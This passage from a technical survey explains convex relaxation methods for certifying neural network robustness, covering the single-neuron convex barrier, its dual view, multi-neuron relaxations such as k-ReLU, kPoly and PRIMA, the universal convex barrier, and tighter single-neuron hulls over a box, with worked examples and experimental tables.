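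Avaljot Singh and colleagues automated the translation in Neuton, the compiler behind SkipPoly. Neuton infers from the specification how the arrays must line up, and its developers prove that the resulting code computes the same values as the specification. They tested it on 32 networks with eight verifiers: four established ones (IBP, DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN-IBP), two that had been specified but never run, and two new ones. For the established methods, the compiled code was about as fast as libraries hand-optimised by experts. Much of this speed comes from storing only the blocks of coefficients that matter and from merging common sequences of operations. Without these optimisations, the code was 30 times slower on average and often crashed or timed out.

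Together, the two tools cover most of the steps from a verifier's mathematics to a running program, but they do not yet cover rounding. The DeepPoly specification that ProveSound checks uses real numbers and has no outward rounding, so its soundness proof does not extend to the floating-point code that Neuton generates.

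## The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

Even with exact arithmetic and bug-free code, DeepPoly cannot prove some true properties. In the small network of Yang and colleagues, neither any other lower line nor the full triangle would have helped. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Hadi Salman and colleagues describe the best possible method that relaxes each activation separately, and measure how well it performs.

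### The best relaxation of each activation

To certify a property, a verifier has to find the minimum of some weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values over the input region. The network enters this problem as a list of constraints, for every layer i:

zᵢ = Wᵢxᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ,  xᵢ = σ(zᵢ),  lᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ uᵢ.

The affine equations cause no difficulty. The problem is hard because of the equations xᵢ = σ(zᵢ), whose graphs are not straight. Salman and colleagues replace each of them by two inequalities,

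σ_low(zᵢ) ≤ xᵢ ≤ σ_up(zᵢ),

where σ_low is a convex function that never exceeds σ between lᵢ and uᵢ, and σ_up is a concave function that never falls below it. The allowed points now form a convex set that contains all the true ones. A solver can therefore find the minimum efficiently, and this minimum is a lower bound on the true one.

The tightest choice is the greatest convex function below σ and the smallest concave function above it. Together they enclose exactly the convex hull of the graph. ReLU is convex, so its best lower function is max(0, z) itself. A concave function cannot lie below the line between two of its points, so the best upper function is the line that joins the two ends of the ReLU graph. These bounds give the triangle relaxation, which turns the whole problem into a linear program.

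A wider interval from lᵢ to uᵢ gives a larger triangle and therefore a looser relaxation. The optimal method finds the intervals by solving the same kind of linear program for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, before it checks the property.

Most of the verifiers in the previous sections are cheaper versions of this method:

| Verifier | What it keeps for an unstable ReLU | How it finds the bound |
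|---|---|---|
| Optimal method | The whole triangle | Linear programs, solved exactly |
| DeepPoly, CROWN | The upper line and one lower line | Backsubstitution |
| Fast-Lin, DeepZ | The upper line and a parallel lower line | Substitution or noise terms |
| IBP | The range of the output | One layer at a time |

The shapes that take less computation all contain the triangle over the same interval, and the triangle over an interval contains the triangle over any subinterval. So none of these verifiers can give tighter bounds than the optimal method at any layer.

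### The same limit in the dual view

Other researchers bound the minimum through its Lagrangian dual. They replace each constraint with a penalty for violating it, weighted by a multiplier that the verifier can choose freely. For any multipliers, the minimum of the objective plus the penalties is a valid lower bound, because the network's true values violate no constraint and incur no penalty. The verifier then searches for the multipliers that give the highest bound.

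Wong and Kolter applied this to the relaxed constraints. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues applied it to the exact equations xᵢ = σ(zᵢ), which looks like a way past the limit because no relaxation occurs anywhere. Salman and colleagues prove that the best bound is nevertheless the same. With the constraints turned into penalties, the minimisation splits into a small problem for each neuron:

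minimise μz − λσ(z) over l ≤ z ≤ u,

where μ and λ are prices. The quantity to minimise is linear in the pair (z, σ(z)), and a linear function has the same minimum over a curve as over the curve's convex hull. For a ReLU, the dual therefore gives the same answer as if the triangle had been there from the start.

They also prove that the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimum. Both results cover ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max pooling over non-overlapping windows. The dual still has a practical advantage, because a verifier can stop solving it at any time and keep a valid bound.

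### How two neurons lose precision

The example network from the earlier sections contains the neuron

x₇ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. Its true maximum is 2. Both ReLUs have inputs from −2 to 2, and the linear program returns a maximum of 3, no better than DeepPoly.

At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both ReLUs have input 1 and output 1, but each triangle allows an output of 1.5. Any convex relaxation of a single neuron must allow this output, because it contains both ends of the graph, (−2, 0) and (2, 2), and therefore also their weighted average ¼(−2, 0) + ¾(2, 2) = (1, 1.5).

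For both neurons to output 1.5 at once, the average would have to include cases where both inputs are 2. This is impossible because the two inputs add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2. The possible pairs of inputs form a diamond, but the two triangles together are the convex hull over the square around it. The linear program keeps the equations for the two inputs, so it excludes the corner (2, 2) itself, but it still allows outputs that are averages involving that corner.

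Over the diamond, the two outputs never add up to more than 2. Separate relaxations cannot supply this inequality because it links two neurons. The joint relaxations in the next section add inequalities of this kind. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* describes the same loss in terms of attacks. The verifier allows a separate worst-case perturbation for each neuron in a layer, although a real input must be the same for all of them. Tighter intervals would not help here because −2 to 2 is the exact range of both inputs.

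Relaxing a single unstable neuron can also lose precision. In the network of Yang and colleagues, y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) over the same box. At x₁ = x₂ = −1 the ReLU's input is 0, and the triangle allows y₁ = 1 because 0 is halfway between −2 and 2, where the ReLU outputs 0 and 2. A convex hull over both inputs would force y₁ = 0 there, because (−1, −1) is a corner of the box and not an average of other points in it. The triangle depends only on x₁ − x₂, so it gives the same bounds at this corner as at the centre of the box.

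### The 22-CPU-year experiment

These examples show that the optimal method can fail, but not how much it loses on trained networks. To find out, Salman and colleagues ran it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. A network with 10,000 neurons needs roughly 10,000 linear programs per image. If each program takes ten seconds, ten images take about 11 days on one processor. For the full experiment, they solved around 100 million linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 nodes, using more than 22 years of processor time.

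They compared the optimal method with Wong and Kolter's fast procedure, which gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin, and with PGD attacks. They also ran an exact solver, limited to one hour, that treats the state of each ReLU as a yes-or-no variable. The table shows some of the results for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained in three ways. All figures are shares of the test images. The true robust error is at least the PGD figure and at most the figure in either of the last two columns.

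| Training | Radius ε | Errors found by PGD | True error, from exact solver | Not certified by optimal method | Not certified by fast procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.1% | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Against PGD | 0.03 | 4.2% | 4.2–5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| Against PGD | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| With Wong and Kolter's bounds | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
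| With Wong and Kolter's bounds | 0.3 | 57.3% | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

On the networks with normal training or training against PGD, the optimal method closed between 3% and 36% of the gap between the fast procedure and the attack. PGD may have missed some errors, which would explain part of the remaining gap, but the exact solver's results rule this out as the main explanation in several cases. For the network trained against PGD at a radius of 0.1, the relaxation caused the optimal method to certify 27 percentage points fewer of the images than the exact solver did, even though the solver ran out of time on many others.

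On a network trained with Wong and Kolter's bounds, however, the optimal method came within 0.3 percentage points of the exact answer at a radius of 0.3. But that network misclassified 39% of the unaltered images.

In a second test, Salman and colleagues searched for the largest radius each method could certify, using ten images per network. The networks included convolutional ones and some with nine hidden layers. The table gives averages for four of the networks.

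| Network | Training | Fast procedure | Optimal method | PGD finds an error at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | Normal | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.053 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Against PGD | 0.073 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| MNIST, nine hidden layers of 500 | Against PGD | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.129 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Normal | 0.0075 | 0.0085 | 0.0201 |

Across the trained MNIST networks, the optimal method raised the average certified radius by 5% to 43%. PGD still needed a radius 1.5 to 5 times as large to find an error in networks trained normally or against attacks. With Wong and Kolter's training, the factor stayed below 1.5. On CIFAR-10 it ranged from about 1.3 to 2.1, and was not clearly smaller with Wong and Kolter's training than with training against PGD. The test used only ten images. It also had no exact solver, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes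 from the attack.

The gains look small for the computation involved. On other networks, CROWN had already certified ℓ∞ radii more than a fifth larger than Fast-Lin's in about twice the time. Fast methods may therefore already provide much of what the linear programs can, and a faster solver for those programs would not have changed the overall conclusion.

### What the word "barrier" covers

For a given network, region and property, the single-neuron convex barrier is the optimum of the linear program that uses the triangle relaxation at every unstable ReLU. If that optimum is zero or less, no verifier that relaxes each activation separately, as a function of its scalar input, can certify the property. The optimum varies from network to network, and for some networks it is close to the true minimum.

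Other convex methods can overcome this limit. In 2018, Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues proposed a semidefinite relaxation that rewrites each ReLU as a quadratic constraint and accounts for interactions between neurons in a layer. Salman and colleagues note that it is sometimes tighter than their linear program and sometimes looser, for instance when a layer has only one neuron. Splitting an unstable neuron into its two cases also removes the need for the triangle relaxation, because the ReLU is affine in each case.

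The name "single-neuron barrier" can mislead, because a method can get past the barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) does this by taking the convex hull over all the inputs of the weighted sum before the ReLU, as in the corner example above. A later section explains that relaxation.

Some papers use "barrier" more loosely. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) applies it to the weakness of the triangle relaxation, and describes a solver for a tighter single-neuron relaxation as overcoming the barrier. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) uses it to mean that single-neuron relaxations cannot give exact bounds for every ReLU network. In that sense, joint relaxations also have a barrier, though a different one.

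The barrier also does not prevent training a network that is easy to certify. Salman and colleagues point to the success of interval-based training, whose bounds are far looser than those of the triangle relaxation.

### Functions that single-neuron relaxations can analyse exactly

If training can adapt a network to a relaxation, it matters which functions have a suitable network. Baader, Müller and colleagues studied this in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) for continuous piecewise linear functions, which are the functions that ReLU networks compute. They call a relaxation precise for a network if, on every box in the domain, the computed lower and upper bounds equal the network's true minimum and maximum. A relaxation can express a class of functions if, for every function in the class, it is precise for some finite ReLU network that computes the function.

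For functions of one variable, the answers were as follows when the paper appeared:

| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Yes | No | No |
| DeepPoly with one fixed lower slope, 0 or 1 | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Joint hull of all neurons in a layer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The function |x| shows how the network and the relaxation have to match. Two networks that compute it are

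ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)  and  −x + 2·ReLU(x).

On the interval from −1 to 1, DeepPoly with slope 0 gives the exact range, 0 to 1, for the first network. For the second network, it replaces the ReLU with 0 in the lower bound, which leaves −x, with a minimum of −1. The triangle relaxation is exact for both networks because it also keeps the bound ReLU(x) ≥ x.

This difference grows with the number of bends in the function. A convex function with n linear pieces has n − 1 bends, and a network with one hidden layer can produce each bend with a ReLU that opens to the left or to the right. Baader and colleagues prove that the triangle is precise for all 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations of these directions. Among networks that express the function as a constant plus positively weighted ReLUs, DeepPoly with slope 0 is precise for exactly one. They suggest that training with tighter relaxations could therefore find better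 networks if the optimisation problems were solved, but they did not test this.

The positive results do not extend to functions of two variables. The central theorem is that the triangle relaxation is imprecise for every finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y). Since max is convex and monotone, single-neuron relaxations cannot express even the convex, monotone piecewise linear functions of two variables.

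The proof reduces an arbitrary network to a single ReLU:

1. A finite network has finitely many linear regions. Some point on the diagonal x = y therefore has a small neighbourhood in which every ReLU either keeps its state or switches exactly on the diagonal.
2. Within this neighbourhood, the layers can collapse into one, without making the triangle analysis any looser. What remains is b + w₁x + w₂y + α·ReLU(x − y).
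3. Only one choice of constants makes this expression equal to max(x, y), namely y + ReLU(x − y).
4. After shifting and rescaling, the neighbourhood contains the box with x and y between 0 and 1. The upper line there is ReLU(x − y) ≤ 0.5(x − y) + 0.5, so the computed bound is 0.5(x + y) + 0.5. At x = y = 1 this is 1.5, while the true maximum is 1.

The true range is easy to find in this case because max increases in both variables, so its minimum and maximum over the box are max(0, 0) and max(1, 1). The theorem also depends on building max out of ReLUs. A max-pooling unit with the same two inputs would cause no loss of precision, because the convex hull of its graph over the box goes no higher than 1.

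Baader and colleagues conclude that single-neuron relaxations fundamentally limit what networks can express. This holds for exact analysis on every box, which is stricter than certification usually requires. A property that holds by some margin can be proved without exact bounds. For example, the upper bound of 1.5 for y + ReLU(x − y) proves that the output stays below 2 when x and y lie between 0 and 1. If a property needs tighter bounds, the 2019 approximation theorem for intervals, described earlier, guarantees a ReLU network close to max whose interval bounds are as near to the true range as desired. The triangle relaxation is at least as precise as intervals on that network.

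## Relaxing several neurons together

In the example network, an inequality linking x₅ and x₆ would reduce the upper bound on their sum from 3 to the true maximum of 2. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) shows how a verifier can find such inequalities automatically. Its method, k-ReLU, relaxes k neurons of the same layer together.

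### How k-ReLU works

If we fix the sign of every input to a layer with n unstable ReLUs, each ReLU becomes affine and the relaxation loses nothing. The tightest convex relaxation of the whole layer is therefore the convex hull of the results for all 2ⁿ sign patterns, but a layer with 200 unstable neurons has far too many patterns to enumerate. k-ReLU divides the neurons into groups of k and computes one hull per group. With k = 2, those 200 neurons need 100 hulls with four sign patterns each.

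For a group with inputs x₁, …, xₖ and outputs y₁, …, yₖ, the method has four steps:

1. **Bound the inputs jointly.** For every choice of coefficients aᵢ from {−1, 0, 1}, except all zeros, DeepPoly computes an upper bound on a₁x₁ + … + aₖxₖ. These 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities define a polyhedron P that contains every combination of inputs that can occur.
2. **Split P by sign.** In each of the 2ᵏ cases, every neuron has either xᵢ ≥ 0 and yᵢ = xᵢ, or xᵢ ≤ 0 and yᵢ = 0.
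3. **Take the convex hull** K of all the cases, in the 2k variables x₁, …, xₖ, y₁, …, yₖ.
4. **Intersect.** The verifier adds the inequalities of every group's hull to the set S that DeepPoly has already computed, which gives S ∩ K₁ ∩ K₂ ∩ ….

The result is sound because every true combination of inputs lies in P and belongs to at least one sign case, so it lies in K.

Choices with a single non-zero coefficient give the ordinary bounds on each input. The others relate the inputs to each other, and all of the gain comes from them. If P were the box of the separate intervals, the joint hull would be the product of the k triangles, and grouping would achieve nothing. When P excludes part of the box, the hull excludes points that the triangles allow. Singh and colleagues report that the coefficients −1, 0 and 1 gave the best precision in their experiments, but P can then only approximate relations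 with other coefficients, such as x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 2.

### An example where two neurons are enough

The paper's example starts like the network from the earlier sections. The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and x₅ and x₆ are the ReLUs of x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂. The next neuron is x₇ = x₅ + 2x₆, and the property to prove is x₇ ≤ 4.

With the upper line of each triangle, the bound is

x₇ ≤ (0.5x₃ + 1) + 2(0.5x₄ + 1) = 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 3 ≤ 5.

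The full triangle relaxation gives 5 as well, so no single-neuron method can prove the property.

For k = 2, the first step produces eight inequalities. Four of them keep x₃ and x₄ between −2 and 2. The other four bound x₃ + x₄ and x₃ − x₄ between −2 and 2, and together they describe the diamond

|x₃| + |x₄| ≤ 2.

The identity 2·ReLU(x) − x = |x| turns this fact about the inputs into one that includes the outputs:

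2x₅ + 2x₆ − x₃ − x₄ ≤ 2.

All true points satisfy this inequality. Since it is linear, all points of their convex hull satisfy it too, so it is a valid part of the relaxation. It gives x₅ + x₆ ≤ 1 + x₁ ≤ 2. Adding the ordinary bound x₆ ≤ 2 yields x₇ ≤ 4, which proves the property. The bound is exact, because x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 give x₅ = 0 and x₆ = 2. (The caption of the paper's figure gives the property as a bound of 2, which is a misprint.)

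The joint inequality and the four lower bounds x₅ ≥ 0, x₅ ≥ x₃, x₆ ≥ 0 and x₆ ≥ x₄ describe the hull completely. The hull has five corners, at which (x₃, x₄) is (0, 0), (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) or (0, −2) and the outputs are the true ReLU values. A weighted sum of the four variables is largest at a corner, so this relaxation gives the exact maximum of any such sum, including the 2 for x₅ + x₆. It also uses one inequality fewer than the two triangles, because the joint inequality makes both of their upper lines redundant.

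### Choosing groups and approximating larger ones

Singh and colleagues group together the neurons whose triangles have the largest area, −lu/2, which are the neurons that lose the most precision individually. However, the area does not measure how strongly the inputs of two neurons depend on each other, which determines how much a joint hull can gain. On 100 regions for a small convolutional MNIST network, the verifier certified 35 with this grouping and 34 with random groups. The NeurIPS reviews of *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (2019) include the objection that both the groups and the polyhedron P require an arbitrary choice, though the choice of groups made little difference in this test.

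The size of the groups matters more for the computation. A pair needs 8 input inequalities and 4 sign cases, a group of three needs 26 and 8, and a group of five needs 242 and 32, with a hull in ten dimensions. Singh and colleagues therefore compute exact hulls only for groups of two or three neurons.

For larger groups, the verifier intersects the hulls of all smaller subsets. For a group of five neurons, it computes ten hulls of three neurons each instead of one large hull. Each neuron appears in six of these subsets, but would appear in only one if the neurons were divided into separate groups of three. The overlap makes the result tighter than separate groups would, but the intersection cannot produce an inequality that needs four or five neurons at once.

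### What kPoly certified

The verifier kPoly combines k-ReLU with DeepPoly. When DeepPoly alone fails to prove a property, kPoly adds the joint inequalities and checks the property again with linear programming. On fully connected networks, it also uses these inequalities earlier to narrow the range of each ReLU's input. DeepPoly can then bound that ReLU with tighter lines, which improves the bounds in all later layers.

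Singh and colleagues first measured the effect on an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons. They propagated an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.015 through the network and computed the volume of the resulting box around the ten output scores. The last column gives the side length of a ten-dimensional cube with the same volume as each box.

| Neurons relaxed together | Volume of the output box | Side of an equal cube |
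|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 · 10¹⁴ | 29 |
| 2 | 5.1 · 10⁷ | 5.9 |
| 3 | 3.0 · 10⁵ | 3.5 |

The volume is the product of ten output ranges, so its fall of nine orders of magnitude means that a typical range is about eight times narrower with groups of three neurons than with separate triangles. Grouping neurons in pairs already gives most of that gain.

The main comparison covers the correctly classified images among the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. RefineZono, the third verifier, refines DeepZ's results with optimisation solvers. Each entry gives the number of certified regions, with the average time per image in brackets.

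| Network | Training | Radius ε | Correct images | DeepPoly | RefineZono | kPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | Normal | 0.026 | 960 | 160 (0.3 s) | 312 (310 s) | 441 (307 s) |
| MNIST, 9 × 100 | Normal | 0.026 | 947 | 182 (0.4 s) | 304 (411 s) | 369 (171 s) |
| MNIST, 6 × 200 | Normal | 0.015 | 972 | 292 (0.5 s) | 341 (570 s) | 574 (187 s) |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | Normal | 0.015 | 950 | 259 (0.9 s) | 316 (860 s) | 506 (464 s) |
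| MNIST, ConvSmall | Normal | 0.12 | 980 | 158 (3 s) | 179 (707 s) | 347 (477 s) |
| MNIST, ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.3 | 929 | 711 (21 s) | 648 (285 s) | 736 (40 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | Against PGD | 2/255 | 630 | 359 (4 s) | 347 (716 s) | 399 (86 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | Against PGD | 2/255 | 631 | 421 (43 s) | 305 (592 s) | 459 (346 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Wong and Kolter's bounds | 8/255 | 290 | 243 (12 s) | 243 (27 s) | 245 (91 s) |

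kPoly certified the most regions on every network. On the five normally trained networks, it certified between 19% and 30% more of the correctly classified images than DeepPoly, measured in percentage points. On the four networks with a defence, the gain was between 1 and 6 points. This agrees with Salman and colleagues' finding that single-neuron relaxations lose least on networks trained to be easy to certify.

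The clearest case is the residual network, which has 107,496 neurons and was trained for certification. The joint relaxation added only two regions to the 243 that DeepPoly had already certified. One of the NeurIPS reviewers had called the submission's verified shares low and asked for tests on networks trained this way, and the published paper includes this one.

The paper states that kPoly is faster than RefineZono on all networks, but in its results for the residual network, kPoly took 91 seconds and RefineZono took 27. DeepPoly was faster than both on every network, by a factor of more than 300 on the fully connected ones.

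Only part of kPoly's gain over DeepPoly comes from relaxing neurons together. Linear programming alone would improve on backsubstitution by using the full triangles. On the fully connected networks, kPoly also encodes the second ReLU layer exactly, with binary variables, when it narrows the input ranges. A test on the first 100 regions for the MNIST ConvSmall network better isolates the effect of grouping neurons. kPoly certified 20 regions with k = 1, taking 9 seconds on average, and 35 with larger groups.

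Singh and colleagues treat the k = 1 run as equivalent to Salman and colleagues' optimal method. But on this network kPoly kept DeepPoly's bounds for the hidden neurons. The optimal method tightens the bounds of each hidden neuron by solving linear programs, so it might have certified more than 20 regions. The comparison shows that joint inequalities help a great deal when both runs start from the same hidden-layer bounds, but not how many of the 15 additional regions lie beyond the single-neuron barrier.

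The paper reports neither attacks nor exact solutions for these networks. On the 9 × 200 network, kPoly left 444 of the 950 images undecided, and some of these images may have adversarial examples.

### PRIMA and cheaper hulls

The hull computation limits how many neurons k-ReLU can relax together. Singh and colleagues note that the computation needed for each hull grows exponentially with k in the worst case. One reason is that exact hull algorithms typically convert between describing a polyhedron by its faces and by its corners, and a polyhedron with few faces can have many corners. For example, a box in 20 dimensions has 40 faces and over a million corners.

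A verifier can replace the exact hull with any convex set that contains it and remain sound. PRIMA, which Mark Niklas Müller and colleagues published in 2022, uses approximations that scale better than the exact hulls.

*A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* describes PRIMA as a generalisation of k-ReLU to arbitrary activation functions. Fixing the sign of a sigmoid's input does not make the function affine, so the hull of its graph has a curved boundary. No finite list of linear inequalities describes this hull exactly, so the verifier has to approximate it even for a single neuron.

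Later work also removed the restriction to one layer. A 2022 method by Huan Zhang and colleagues adds general cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that may link neurons in different layers. Verifiers combine this method with case splitting, which a later section covers.

### A barrier for every convex relaxation

All these methods become more precise with larger groups, but they cannot give exact bounds for every network, however large the groups are. Mao and colleagues showed this in a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR.

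Mao and colleagues start their analysis from P₁, the tightest relaxation that handles one layer at a time. For each layer, P₁ takes the convex hull of all input-output combinations over the set from the previous layer. It relaxes all neurons of the layer together, with no limit on their number or on computing time. They classify k-ReLU and PRIMA as looser versions of P₁.

The first theorem states that for every convex polytope of inputs with more than one point, and for every T > 0, some ReLU network has a true minimum that exceeds P₁'s lower bound by at least T. The same holds for upper bounds. A small network from the proof, here with T = 1, shows why. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, its first hidden layer computes

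u₁ = ReLU(x + 1),  u₂ = ReLU(x),

and the rest of the network computes

f = 2|u₁ − 1| + 2|u₂ − ½|,

with each absolute value built from two ReLUs. As x goes from −1 to 1, the pair (u₁, u₂) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then turns and moves to (2, 1). On this path f is never less than 1. But the convex hull of the path is a triangle, and it contains the point (1, ½), halfway between the two ends. At this point f = 0, so P₁ returns a lower bound of 0 instead of 1. Multiplying the last layer's weights by T increases the error to T.

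Later layers cannot exclude the spurious point (1, ½), because each layer's relaxation must be sound for every point it receives. Mao and colleagues generalize this in a lemma: if a network applies f₁ and then f₂, the lower bound from P₁ is at most the minimum of f₂ over the convex hull of f₁'s outputs. P₁ is therefore inexact whenever f₁ maps the input set to a non-convex set and f₂ reaches its minimum over the hull only at points outside that set.

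This problem does not occur with a single hidden layer, because the output is then a weighted sum of the hidden neurons, and taking the convex hull does not change its minimum. Baader and colleagues had already used networks of this kind to show that joint relaxations can express every piecewise linear function of one variable. The function f above has only one variable, so some other network computes it and allows exact bounds.

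The second theorem covers relaxations that treat several adjacent layers together. A relaxation that spans all L layers of a network takes the hull of the entire input-output graph and is exact. Mao and colleagues prove that if it spans only a fixed fraction α of the layers, for any α < 1, the error can again be arbitrarily large. Their proof inserts identity layers, which pass their inputs on unchanged, between f₁ and f₂ until no window of αL adjacent layers reaches from one to the other. In the example above, if we count affine and ReLU steps as separate layers, f₁ has two layers and f₂ has three. For α = 0.9, adding 55 identity layers gives a total of 60, and a window of 54 layers is too short to connect f₁ and f₂.

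A verifier could delete such idle layers before it starts, so this construction is weak evidence of how well cross-layer relaxations work on ordinary networks, but it does rule out a general guarantee for the relaxation itself. The theorems also extend to sigmoid and tanh networks. Mao and colleagues state that they have formalised all their proofs in Lean, which lets a computer check each step.

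Mao and colleagues therefore consider the term "single-neuron barrier" a misnomer and propose "universal convex barrier" instead. The title of the 2019 paper, *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier*, is correct if "barrier" means the best bound that separate triangles can give for a particular network and property. In the example, k-ReLU proves x₇ ≤ 4, while no single-neuron method can prove a bound below 5. But k-ReLU still cannot give exact bounds for every network, and neither could larger groups of neurons, so the title is wrong if "barrier" means that limit.

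The theorems concern networks built to defeat the relaxation and do not predict the error on a trained network. Because they are worst-case results, they don't support the conclusion in Mao and colleagues' conference poster that the result is a reason not to trade more computation for precision beyond current methods. Whether the additional precision is worth the time depends on how many more properties can be proved with it, and in kPoly's results this varied from 2 regions to 282.

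### Restoring exact bounds

P₁ can become exact if the verifier may change the network without changing the function it computes. Mao and colleagues prove that for every ReLU network f and every input polytope, an equivalent network exists for which P₁ returns the true minimum and maximum of each output. The proof adds a small clipping network at the end. If m and n are the true minimum and maximum of an output y, the new output is

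m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n).

This equals y when y is between m and n, and m or n otherwise, even for spurious values of y from earlier layers. P₁ accounts for the two ReLUs depending on the same y and keeps their difference between 0 and n − m, so its bounds on the new output are exactly m and n. In the example, f ranges from 1 to 3, and P₁ gives the clipped network these bounds even though it still allows f = 0 before the clipping.

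The construction requires m and n in advance, but these are the numbers the verifier is trying to find. It therefore proves that a suitable network exists but gives no way to certify anything. The paper's main text and the poster instead explain the theorem by copying the input into every layer, but copying alone is not enough. In the example, u₁ = x + 1 is already a copy of the input, and carrying it through the later layers would not exclude the point (1, ½).

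The theorem still separates joint relaxations from single-neuron ones. It implies that every continuous piecewise linear function has some network that P₁ can bound exactly, but single-neuron relaxations fail for every network that computes max(x₁, x₂), as the previous section explained.

For that function, a much weaker relaxation than P₁ is enough. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and write the maximum as c + x₂ with c = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. Since x₁ and x₂ are at most 1, we also have c ≤ 1 − x₂, and adding this inequality gives the exact bound c + x₂ ≤ 1. The inequality involves only one unstable ReLU and x₂, the value of a stable neuron in the same layer. k-ReLU cannot produce it because it groups only unstable neurons, and with just one it reduces to the triangle for every k. Repeating the construction gives exact bounds for the maximum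 of any number of inputs.

Alternatively, we can leave the network unchanged and divide the input region. P₁ is exact on a piece if the piece's image remains a convex polytope through the layers. In the example with the path, two pieces are enough. The pair (u₁, u₂) moves along a straight line for x between −1 and 0, and along another for x between 0 and 1, so the hull adds no spurious points on either piece. P₁ then gives a minimum of 1 on both.

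Verifiers that split problems into cases may need many more cases with single-neuron relaxations than with multi-neuron ones. For the maximum of d inputs, Mao and colleagues show that splitting with DeepPoly needs 2ᵈ⁻¹ cases, or 512 for ten inputs, while P₁ needs only one. In this example the time for P₁ grows polynomially with d, so it is also exponentially faster. Their general theorem proves that, under fixed rules for when to stop splitting, the worst-case number of cases is never higher for P₁. The paper's summary of contributions and the poster describe this number as strictly lower, but the two numbers are equal when every neuron is stable. P₁ also takes far more computation per case than DeepPoly, so fewer cases need not mean less time.

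## A tighter relaxation of one neuron over a box

A verifier can also get past the single-neuron convex barrier without grouping neurons, by taking the convex hull over a neuron's whole input vector instead of only its weighted sum. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues derived such a relaxation for inputs in a box in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018). They wanted better ways to write networks as mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers.

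### Two inputs: cutting the square into triangles

Take the neuron y = ReLU(3x₁ + x₂ − 2), with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. Its values at the corners of the square are:

| Corner (x₁, x₂) | Weighted sum | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −2 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

Because the ReLU is convex, the lower side of the hull is the ReLU itself, given by y ≥ 0 and y ≥ 3x₁ + x₂ − 2, and the upper side depends only on the ReLU's values at the four corners of the square. The upper side consists of two flat triangles that meet above one of the square's diagonals. At the centre, the line segment joining the values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) has height 1, and the segment joining the other two values has height 0.5. The upper side can't lie below either segment, so the triangles meet along the first.

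This fold cuts the square into two triangles, and three corner values determine a plane over each:

- through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1): y ≤ x₁ + x₂;
- through (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1): y ≤ 2x₁.

Each plane also lies above the output at the fourth corner, so it lies above the ReLU on the whole square because the ReLU is convex. No convex relaxation is tighter, because every point on the roof the planes form is a weighted average of the corner points on the neuron's graph.

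The triangle relaxation has l = −2 and u = 2, and its upper line is

y ≤ 0.5(3x₁ + x₂ − 2) + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂.

This is the average of the two planes. It touches the roof along the fold and lies above it everywhere else. At (0, 1) it allows an output of 0.5, while the roof allows only the true value, 0.

### The hull for any number of inputs

We can rescale each of a neuron's n inputs, with bounds Lᵢ and Uᵢ, to a variable sᵢ between 0 and 1, where sᵢ = 0 at the bound that makes the weighted sum smallest and sᵢ = 1 at the bound that makes it largest. If the weight wᵢ is negative, sᵢ = 0 corresponds to Uᵢ and sᵢ = 1 to Lᵢ. Moving sᵢ from 0 to 1 raises the sum by aᵢ = |wᵢ|(Uᵢ − Lᵢ). The sum therefore equals l + Σ aᵢsᵢ, where l is its minimum over the box and u is its maximum.

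The two triangles become n! pieces, one for each order of the inputs. An order describes a walk along the edges of the box, from the corner with the smallest sum to the corner with the largest, raising one input at a time. The ReLU outputs 0 until the sum crosses zero, which happens while some input h rises. Every later input i then raises the output by its full aᵢ. Let I be the set of these later inputs. Just after h has risen, the output is

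v(I) = u − Σ aᵢ, summed over i in I,

and interpolation along the walk gives the inequality

y ≤ Σ aᵢsᵢ + v(I)·sₕ, with the sum again over i in I.

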